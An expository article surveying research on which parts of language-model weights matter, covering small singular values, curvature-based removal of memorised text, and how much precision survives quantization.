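The scoring method allows a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On CounterFact, GPT-J could produce only one token, so "the" counted as wrong even if it was a reasonable continuation. LASER may have made the model less likely to choose common words in general. This would improve its score on a test where they are always wrong and worsen its predictions on ordinary text, where they are often right. Both happened, although the paper doesn't test the explanation directly.

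### Evidence that small singular values matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values expected of a random matrix. In all three models, the query matrices, which help determine what each token attends to, had many singular values above this range. The singular values of the attention output matrices stayed much closer to it. In the MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia, some singular values were above the range and others were below it.

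They then checked whether these outliers correspond to anything in the model's activations. They ran text through the model and, for each layer, found the main perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary. They compared each singular vector with all these directions and recorded the best match, where 1 is perfect. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the best match was above 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the singular-value range and much weaker in between. For a random vector with 768 entries, it would be only about 0.12.

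During Pythia's training, the strong patterns began to line up with the activations within the first 1,000 updates, and the weak ones only much later. This late alignment fits the idea that the weak patterns hold refinements, but not the idea that they are remnants of the random starting weights.

To measure how much the patterns matter, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth always increased perplexity the most. For the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values increased it less. But for the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased it more than removing groups from the middle.

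A small singular value can be important because the output also depends on the activations. A pattern with σ = 3 contributes 3 to the output if the activations extend 1 unit in its direction, while a pattern with σ = 0.8 contributes 40 if they extend 50 units. Ranking patterns by singular value treats all inputs as equally likely, which is far from true in a real layer. Staats and colleagues propose a related explanation, that training can weaken one direction relative to the others by giving it a small singular value.

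### Can both findings be right?

Hsu and colleagues compressed models after fine-tuning and found the small singular values essential, but Sharma and colleagues could later remove these values with LASER, which they applied without further training. Staats and colleagues think the disagreement comes from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and, either before or after this training, removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They conclude that much of what a model learns during fine-tuning is stored in its small singular values.

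The experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because a network can adapt during fine-tuning if part of its weights is removed beforehand, but not if that part is removed afterwards. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from this adaptation, even if fine-tuning didn't favour the small singular values. The Pythia results also show that the smallest values matter in the MLP matrices of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

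The two sets of results conflict less when we compare the experiments. LASER changed one matrix, which the search had selected because changing it raised the score on a particular task. Staats and colleagues changed every matrix of a given type and measured the prediction of ordinary text. LASER also made the prediction of ordinary text worse. A weak pattern can be useful on average and still lower the score on a particular set of questions.

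Staats and colleagues also warn that removing small singular values could undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This concern is reasonable if fine-tuning relies on these values, but they didn't test it on an aligned model.

### Choosing a threshold

To use the Marchenko–Pastur law as a filter, researchers must first estimate the size of the noise, because they can't observe it separately from the rest of a trained matrix. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it from the shape of the singular value histogram. They used three small image networks, chosen partly because their singular values fit the random law better than those of large models do.

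The two methods gave similar thresholds. In one layer with 512 singular values, the methods placed 20 and 17 above the threshold after training on handwritten digits, and 95 and 112 after training on CIFAR-10. When the researchers removed the singular values below the threshold from all layers of a network called LeNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3% with either method.

In AlexNet, the largest of the three, a layer with 4,096 singular values had only 10 or 11 above the edge. Both image datasets have ten classes, so the layer may need little more than one strong pattern for each class. Small image networks can apparently lose most of their patterns and still work, though this doesn't mean language models can.

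Even in a small network, a layer that looks entirely random may be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained network. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks, starting with the smallest, until they had removed 80% of the singular values' total size. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with random layers fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use small details of the random layers' output.

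### Removing outliers from attention

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied the same law to the attention matrices of 11 language models and tested it on four of them. They removed either all the singular values above the estimated edge or a random selection of those below it. The table shows accuracy before and after removal on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short scene; MMLU, which consists of exam questions; and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

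| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All above the edge (34% of the total) | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | Random, below the edge (27%) | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random, below the edge (36%) | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random, below the edge, value matrices only (21%) | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |
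| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The large singular values are clearly essential to Mistral, but the small ones matter too. After their removal, LLaMA-1 hardly changed on HellaSwag and PIQA but lost more than half of its margin over guessing on MMLU. Knowledge of many separate subjects may depend on more and weaker patterns than common sense does. In LLaMA-3, removing about a fifth of the singular values from the value matrices reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing. These matrices are smaller in this model because several attention heads share them, and Dewage and colleagues suggest that this spreads the learned information over many singular values.

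Dewage and colleagues warn that the random law is only a proxy for noise, because trained weights aren't random Gaussian numbers, and that the part below the edge also contains learned structure. The location of the edge is also doubtful. They estimate the noise from the median singular value with an approximate formula, which would count about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix as outliers. The figure for LLaMA-2's query matrices was not much higher, at 37%. "All above the edge" therefore means roughly the largest third of the singular values, many of which might not stand out by a stricter test. Dewage and colleagues also removed the large values from one model and the small values from others, so the rows of the table aren't directly comparable.

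### Singular vectors as words

Singular vectors may also make weights easier to read. In 2022, two researchers at the company that surveyed GPT-2's weights tried to translate the model's singular vectors into words. GPT-2 chooses its next token by comparing the final residual stream with a stored vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. Many of its matrices read from or write to the residual stream, so their singular vectors on that side have as many entries as the token vectors. The researchers skipped the rest of the network, compared each of these singular vectors with the token vectors and listed the closest matches.

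Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head near the end of GPT-2-medium, separate singular vectors matched words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Reversing a vector gives a second list, and in another head the two lists were about fire and ice. When the researchers used random matrices instead, the themes disappeared, so the token vectors alone don't produce them.

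To measure how often this worked, they read the lists for the 40 strongest vectors in each of the model's 24 MLP input matrices, 960 in all, and counted a list as interpretable if about 70% to 80% of its tokens shared a theme. The share of interpretable lists was highest in the later layers and low in the early ones. The list for the strongest vector in each matrix usually had no theme, only very common or very rare tokens.

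GPT-3 labeled the 30 strongest vectors in each MLP matrix of three GPT-2 models and found a theme in about 70% to 80% of them. But it tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and adding a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this. Its counts also differed from those of human labelers, who found fewer themes as the vectors became weaker, while GPT-3 found about as many throughout.

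Large parts of the model remained unreadable. The method didn't work for the matrices that decide which tokens attend to which, perhaps because they deal with grammar and position rather than topics. In the MLP matrices, the lists generally stopped making sense by about the hundredth vector out of 1,024. The readable patterns are therefore mostly the strong ones, and the unreadable ones include the weakest, which mattered more than the middle ones in Pythia's MLP matrices.

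The printed examples make the weights look more legible than they are. GPT-2-medium has 384 attention heads with 64 patterns each and two lists per pattern, or about 49,000 lists. A few impressive ones from a late layer would be easy to find even if most were meaningless. The researchers also printed a head that was hard to interpret and published a notebook for checking the others. But their systematic counts covered only the strongest vectors of the MLP matrices, and they had no agreed standard for what qualifies as a theme.

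A list of similar words also doesn't show what a pattern does when the model runs. To test the fire pattern's effect, the researchers deleted it from its head and gave the model a sentence that called for the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell more than when they deleted other patterns from the same head, and it rose when they deleted a pattern associated with ice. The labels therefore had some predictive value. But deleting one pattern rarely changed what the model wrote, because other layers did similar work.

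Singular vectors also have mathematical limits on what they can reveal. If two singular values are equal, their vectors aren't unique. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, has two singular values of 1, and any two directions at right angles will serve as its singular vectors. When two values are close, a small change to the weights can mix their vectors and blur two themes together. And since singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, a matrix with 1,024 of them can't give each feature its own vector if the model stores more than 1,024 features.

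## Removing the directions to which the loss is least sensitive

Unlike singular values, curvature measures how much the loss depends on a pattern in the weights. Researchers have used it since 1990 to choose which weights to delete. In 2025, a group at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used it to separate what a language model has memorised from its more general abilities.

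### Steep and flat directions

Suppose that a network has two weights, and that x and y are their distances from the trained values. If the loss rises by

100x² + y²

then moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.01. The curvature is the second derivative of the loss, here 200 for x and 2 for y. Near a minimum, the rise in loss is half the curvature times the square of the step.

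A ranking by curvature can differ from a ranking by size. Suppose two trained weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and that setting the first to zero adds 1 to the loss while setting the second to zero adds 0.25. Removing the second weight raises the loss less, although it is five times larger.

Steep and flat directions needn't coincide with single weights. If the same bowl is turned by 45 degrees, the loss rises by

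50(x + y)² + 0.5(x − y)²

Changing either weight alone by 0.1 now adds about 0.5 to the loss. Raising both by 0.1 adds 2, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount adds only 0.02. In a large network, a flat direction may combine millions of weights.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used curvature to shrink a network that reads handwritten digits. They estimated how much the error would rise if they deleted a weight:

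½ × curvature × weight²

They then deleted the weights with the lowest estimates. The formula ignores interactions between weights, and it assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is quadratic, like the bowls above.

The network had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in this order raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in error was accurate for about the first 800 deletions (30% of the weights). After that, the error rose faster than predicted because interactions between weights and the non-quadratic part of the loss became more important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in the error on training or test digits.

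Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions between weights and reported that both Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by size often remove the wrong weights. This can happen in the turned bowl, where deleting one weight seems to raise the loss a lot but raises it very little if the other weight is adjusted to compensate.

Le Cun and colleagues also removed a whole layer from an older digit network. The error on the training digits rose tenfold, but the error on new digits rose by only 50%, and the network classified slightly more of the new digits correctly. Much of what the layer encoded had apparently been useful only for the training examples.

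### Why memorised passages look flat on average

If a network has memorised an example exactly, a small disturbance can destroy the memory, so the loss on that example curves sharply. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used this to identify memorised pictures, although they measured how the loss changes with the picture rather than with the weights. According to *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), this kind of curvature can be used in image generators to find when in training a model begins to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

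Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at the average over many examples, where the relationship reverses. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each depends on its own direction x among the weights, and all depend on a shared direction y, which might help with grammar. The loss on each passage rises by 100x² + y², so it is a hundred times steeper along the passage's own direction than along the shared one.

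In the average loss, the shared direction still contributes y², because every passage uses it. Each private direction affects only one passage in 1,000, so it contributes 100x²/1,000, or 0.1x², and is now ten times flatter than the shared direction. Removing all the private directions would destroy all 1,000 memories and leave the shared ability intact.

The reversal happens only if different passages use different directions. It also applies to anything else that few examples depend on, even if the model hasn't memorised it word for word.

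### Estimating the curvature

Listing every second derivative of the loss is impossible for a large model. A single matrix with 45 million weights, like those in the MLP modules of Vicuna-7B, has about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them. Merullo and colleagues instead used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each matrix separately.

They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix, they recorded the input activations and the gradients at the output, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each output value. A weight has a large effect if its input is often active and the loss is sensitive to its output. K-FAC averages these two factors separately, so it needs only one table for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a matrix of the size above, the two tables have about 138 million entries in total.

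The input table gives a set of perpendicular directions v, each with a strength μ that measures how far the activations extend along it. The output table gives directions u, each with a strength λ that measures the sensitivity of the loss. The weight matrix is then a sum of components, one for every pair of directions:

W = Σ C(i, j) × u_i v_jᵀ, with curvature ≈ λ_i × μ_j

Merullo and colleagues sorted the pairs by curvature and kept those with the highest curvature until they made up a chosen share of the total. They set C to zero for the rest, without retraining. Their ranking doesn't depend on the size of C, whereas Optimal Brain Damage multiplies the curvature by the square of the weight. The edit can therefore remove a large component if its direction has fairly low curvature.

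### The fall in recitation

The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. Merullo and colleagues collected passages from this text in which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They used half of these passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove, and tested the result on the other half. A second test used 512 historical quotations that were not used to make these choices.

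The best setting kept 60% of the total curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The table compares this edit with removing small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of passages to learn which weights to switch off. Lower perplexity on ordinary text is better.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
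|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Flat directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The edit worked on quotations it had not been tuned on, so memorised passages seem to have something in common beyond their wording. But it also raised perplexity by the equivalent of about 0.18 nats per token, more than four times the largest increase that LASER caused in GPT-J, so the flat directions were useful for ordinary text too.

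Removing small singular values worked about as well in this model and needed no curvature estimate. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1B version, which still completed 27.7% of the quotations after that edit and 39.6% after the removal of small singular values.

The edit did not completely erase the memorised text either. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect that further training could also bring memorised text back.

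Removing the flat directions improved the performance of an image model. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the pictures random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these pictures given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Much of what the edit removed was therefore harmful, as one would expect after training on wrong labels.

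### Reasoning, facts and arithmetic

The language model's other abilities did not all suffer equally. The table shows its scores before and after the edit, in per cent.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Detecting formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Working out the order of seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
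| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA (facts, from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

Performance on logical tasks changed little. It rose modestly on true/false expressions, which are easy to get right by chance. Performance fell most on arithmetic, and it fell on factual questions mainly when the model had to answer from memory.

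In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. The helix of waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other language models would be an example of such machinery. Low average curvature is consistent with both explanations, because it indicates only that most text doesn't depend on a direction.

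Rare facts were more vulnerable than common ones. The model's accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, but it could name the largest city of a country about as well as before. LASER, by contrast, helped GPT-J most with rare facts, but its search was designed to improve answers rather than reduce recitation.

If "noise" means whatever can be removed without much effect on the average loss, then some of a model's knowledge about who runs which company counts as noise. A fact that is useful for predicting only one passage in a million has little effect on the average loss over ordinary text, even if the weights store it exactly.

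### Writing facts into flat directions

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) instead used flat directions to store new facts. They estimated the curvature of five MLP matrices in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from Wikipedia text, again with K-FAC. They then trained the model on 3,000 facts and removed the part of each update that lay in steep directions.

The model's accuracy on these facts rose from 2.1% to 80.5% when tested with a question-and-answer prompt, and reached 57.4% without one. Its score on the MMLU exam questions stayed at 69.5%, and its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it only 46.8% of the facts and lowered its GSM8K score to 50.0%. Directions that most text hardly uses can evidently hold thousands of specific facts.

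GSM8K scores fell by a third when Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions, but not when Ikram and colleagues trained in them. The experiments used different models and matrices, so they aren't directly comparable. The interventions also differ, since removal deletes the weights' component in those directions, while training adds to it and may preserve the information already there.

### Dependence on the data and the cut-off

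Curvature describes the loss only near the trained weights, but setting thousands of components to zero can move the weights far away. K-FAC adds a second approximation because it only estimates the curvature. Ikram and colleagues compared it with the exact curvature on a small image network, and using K-FAC preserved the network's existing abilities almost as well.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the removal experiment in small networks. They calculated each layer's Fisher information, a form of curvature, directly rather than approximating it with K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer, the network classified ordinary pictures almost as well as before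 but gave the memorised label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off could remove the memorised labels and preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The result also depended on which data were used to estimate the curvature. In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the ordinary pictures wrong labels. When they estimated the curvature of all layers from correctly labelled pictures alone, the steep directions mostly held what the network had learned about the real classes. When they included the mislabelled pictures, the separation between this learning and the memorised labels largely disappeared across the network as a whole, though some layers still showed it. Someone who wants to remove unknown memorised content from a language model can't first exclude that content from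 the sample used to estimate the curvature.

By contrast, Ikram and colleagues found that 100 text samples were enough to protect the model's general abilities, and that the exact cut-off made little difference. Protecting the directions used for most text seems easier than identifying which of the others hold only memorised content. For the second task, Merullo and colleagues needed known memorised passages to choose the layers and the cut-off. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as "not yet mature" and sometimes heavy-handed.

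A simple linear model explains why a perfect cut-off may not exist. Bernstein and colleagues gave it r useful features and d random ones with a variance of 1, which it could use only to memorise wrong labels. In such a model, a feature's curvature is proportional to its variance. With n training examples, a useful feature blends into the random ones if its variance is below

1 + √(d/(n − r))

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Removing the flat directions removes part of every useful feature below this threshold. When few labels were wrong, the model predicted best with all its directions intact. Removing some directions improved its predictions only when enough labels were wrong to outweigh the loss of useful features.

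## Rounding weights to fewer bits

Rounding changes nearly every weight a little but keeps the overall pattern, whereas removing a direction from a matrix deletes part of its content. Companies round the weights of language models to save memory, a practice called quantization, so researchers have measured in detail how much precision the models need. The last few bits of a weight look random, and models can usually work without them.

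### How a weight is stored

Most recent language models use 16 bits for each weight, in a format called bfloat16 (BF16). One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

The weight −0.18, for example, is stored with the exponent 124 and the fraction 56, which give −1/8 × 1.4375, or about −0.1797. The next possible value is about 0.001 away. The exponent fixes the size of a weight to within a factor of two, and the fraction determines where the weight falls within that range.

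Quantization replaces weights with whole-number codes that share a step size. Four bits allow 16 codes, from −8 to 7, so a step of 0.1 gives levels from −0.8 to 0.7. Three bits allow only eight codes, so covering about the same range requires a step of 0.2.

| Original weight | 4 bits | Error | 3 bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| −0.33 | −0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 | −0.07 |
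| 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The mean squared error is 0.00102 with four bits and 0.00382 with three, almost four times as much. In general, rounding with a step of s produces errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, with a mean square of s²/12. Removing a bit doubles the step, which quadruples the mean squared error.

If the weights follow a bell curve and the levels cover four standard deviations on either side, the mean squared error is 0.008% of the weights' mean square with eight bits, 2% with four, 8% with three and 33% with two. Common methods reduce this error by choosing a separate step size for each group of about 128 weights. Some also keep a few especially important weights exact.

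Methods such as GPTQ, one of the most widely used, also let rounding errors cancel out. Suppose two inputs are always equal, both their weights are 0.14, and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, although the correct sum is 0.28. Adding the first weight's error of 0.04 to the second weight before rounding it gives 0.18, which rounds to 0.2. The sum is then 0.3, which is closer to 0.28, although the second weight is now further from its original value. GPTQ needs sample text to measure how the inputs vary together, which determines which errors can cancel.

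### The bits that look random

A lossless code reproduces every weight exactly. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured how much such a code could save in BF16 models. The signs and fractions were close to random, so they left these uncompressed. The eight-bit exponents had an entropy of only about 2.6 bits, and about 40 of the 256 possible values occurred. They gave the common exponents shorter codes, which reduced 15 models from 16 bits per weight to between 10.9 and 11.5. Llama-3.1-405B shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes and produced identical outputs.

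Random numbers drawn from a bell curve would compress about as well as the weights. With a standard deviation of 1, 30% of the numbers have an absolute value between 1/2 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 1/4 and 1/2. Each of these ranges has its own exponent, and the entropy of the exponents is about 2.5 bits per number. The compression therefore comes from how often each exponent occurs, not from how the weights are arranged.

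*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* extends the measurement to other formats, in models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. The entropy was 10 to 12 bits per weight in BF16, 4 to 5 bits after rounding to 8-bit integers, and 0.6 to 1.0 bits after rounding to 4-bit integers. The 4-bit entropy is so low because a few very large weights stretch the range of the levels, so most of the others round to zero. If the weights followed a bell curve, an entropy of 0.7 bits would mean that about 87% of them had rounded to zero.

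The largest of these gaps appear only after rounding, which has already altered the weights, although the paper presents the gaps as room for up to a tenfold reduction "without altering any weight values". A low entropy also doesn't show that the rounded model still works. Formats that give each group of weights its own step size can be compressed less, because they use only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many bits as their entropy requires.

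### Rounding to eight, four, three and two bits

About 11 of the 16 bits in a BF16 weight are therefore incompressible, but models can do without most of these too. Rounding the weights to eight bits rarely lowers test scores by much. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. One rounds both weights and activations to eight bits, and the other rounds only the weights, to four bits. One exception at eight bits, cited by Zhang and colleagues, is a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights whose average score fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, although its activations had also lost precision.

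With fewer bits, the damage depends on the task and the size of the model. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of several reasoning models. The table shows the scores of two of them, in per cent, at 16 bits per weight and after GPTQ rounded the weights to 4 and 3 bits.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 76.7 → 73.3 → 63.3 | 86.7 → 86.7 → 83.3 |
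| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 70 → 68 → 52 | 71 → 74 → 74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94 → 95 → 92 | 97 → 95 → 94 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 92 → 90 → 88 | 89 → 90 → 84 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 50 → 49 → 49 | 59 → 59 → 56 |

The AIME25 scores come from only 30 questions and the others from 100, so differences of a few points may be chance. The larger model also has a different design, using only some of its weights for each token. Still, rounding to three bits clearly hurt the smaller model on hard problems and hardly affected it on easy ones. Lian and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over many steps of reasoning.

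The rounding method mattered at least as much as the number of bits. With simple rounding to the nearest level, Qwen3-4B scored 50.0% on AIME25 at four bits, lower than with GPTQ at three. With AWQ, its AIME25 score fell from 80.0% at four bits to 20.0% at three, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 50% to 48%. A researcher who tested only common sense could have mistaken the discarded bits for noise.

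In other measurements, too, scores drop sharply between four and three bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that a Qwen reasoning model with seven billion weights averaged 63.5% with 16 bits, 65.2% with four and 56.0% with three, again using GPTQ. At three bits it lost only one point on GSM8K but more than 15 on AIME. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models*, trained a small network to compress weights. It reduced Qwen3-8B to 3.94 bits per weight, and the average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 70.0% to 69.0%. Four bits aren't safe for every model, however. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports significant losses on all three of its reasoning tests after a model called L1 was rounded to four bits.

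Rounding can also make a model less efficient without changing its accuracy. Lian and colleagues found that rounded models often write longer chains of reasoning. With GPTQ at four bits, the increase averaged 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-30B. At three bits, one method made Qwen3-4B write more than ten times as much on short programming tasks. Rounding therefore doesn't always save time. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds with 16 bits and 292 seconds with four.

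Below three bits, much of the research uses ternary weights, which take only three values, such as −1, 0 and 1 times a scale. Each weight holds at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information but takes up two bits in a simple format. *QTEA* (2026) converts trained models to ternary weights and stores corrections for the most important ones. After conversion, the average test score was 52.7% for Qwen3-14B and 40.3% for Llama3-8B. Perplexity on a standard sample of Wikipedia text was 12 for Qwen and about 24 to 26 for Llama. The original models also differed in ability, so size alone may not explain the gap.

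### More training data, or the end of training?

Models trained on more data seem to tolerate rounding less. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded them. The increase in loss fitted the formula

increase = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits kept. The constants a and b were similar, so the increase depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. It also grows by a fixed factor for each bit removed, as the mean squared error does.

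Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so that disturbing them does more harm. If their formula holds, further training eventually makes a model worse after rounding, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the model improves. Their models were trained on up to about 1,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 2,000 for Llama-3-8B.

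Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of data is the main cause. They rounded the weights of hundreds of intermediate versions of openly published models, the largest with 32 billion weights. In one model, SmolLM3, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant over about ten trillion tokens and rose sharply only near the end of training, when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. Developers usually do this to lower the final loss.

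To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant and then reducing it at the end of each run. Rounding did about the same damage however much data the models were trained on. With the learning-rate schedule that Kumar and colleagues had used, the damage again grew with the data. In a model with 70 million weights, the damage still grew with the data under the new schedule, though more slowly.

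Curvature offers an explanation. If the rounding errors are independent, the expected increase in loss is approximately

(s²/24) × the sum of the curvatures in all directions

because each weight adds half its curvature times the mean squared error, s²/12. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated this sum during training. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when they reduced it, much like the damage from rounding. GPTQ's errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide.

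Changing how a model is trained can also reduce the damage from rounding without using less data. Models trained at higher learning rates lost less from rounding, even when their loss before rounding was similar. Averaging the weights from several moments in training, instead of lowering the learning rate, gave a higher loss at full precision but a lower one after rounding to three bits. The number of bits a model needs therefore depends partly on how its training ended, so it isn't a direct measure of how much the model has learned.

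Weights can also adapt to rounding if training uses the rounded values. Kumar and colleagues describe a model trained this way as having fewer effective weights, N × (1 − e^(−P/g)), where g is another fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which each extra bit helps less than the one before.

### How much a weight can store

Another way to find out how many bits matter is to measure how much information training can store in the weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. A model can therefore predict them only by memorising them.

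Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely tokens takes 10 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, anyone who has the model needs only 2 more bits to identify it, so the model has stored the other 8. Morris and colleagues added up these stored bits over whole datasets and increased the amount of data until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all of the additional bits stored nothing about the data.

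This limit measures how much random data a training method can fit into a network, not how much a model trained on ordinary text has memorised or how many bits its abilities need. When Morris and colleagues trained models on text, those that had reached their limit began to replace memorised detail with general patterns. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could store 3.6 gigabytes of random data, while the training text of a recent model of that size takes up about 7,000 gigabytes.

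Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got a lower estimate, 2 bits per weight, by counting the facts that models learned from invented biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the 3.6 bits as a refinement of this estimate, but that figure was measured on random tokens rather than facts about people. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), the estimate also depends on repetition, falling from 2 bits per weight to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

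Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights of trained models to eight bits made almost no difference to their stored knowledge, while rounding to four bits reduced it from 2 bits per weight to about 0.7. Rounding to four bits loses knowledge even though a weight stores fewer than four, because the knowledge is spread over many weights rather than packed into the first few bits of each, and rounding changes all of them at once.

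Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography test on small models trained with rounded weights from the start. Among those with 25 million weights, the 8-bit model stored 93% as many facts as the 16-bit one, the 4-bit model 58%, the 3-bit model 32% and the ternary model 9%. The ternary model's perplexity was only 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, so most of the damage would not have been apparent from loss alone.

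The ternary models had learned far more earlier in training and then lost it, and a different learning-rate schedule made them retain 2.7 times as much, so the 9% isn't a limit on what ternary weights can store. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also gave every model more facts than it could hold, leaving no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Models with spare capacity should tolerate rounding better, although *Saying, Not Knowing* found that heavily rounded small models still wrote rare words they could no longer define.

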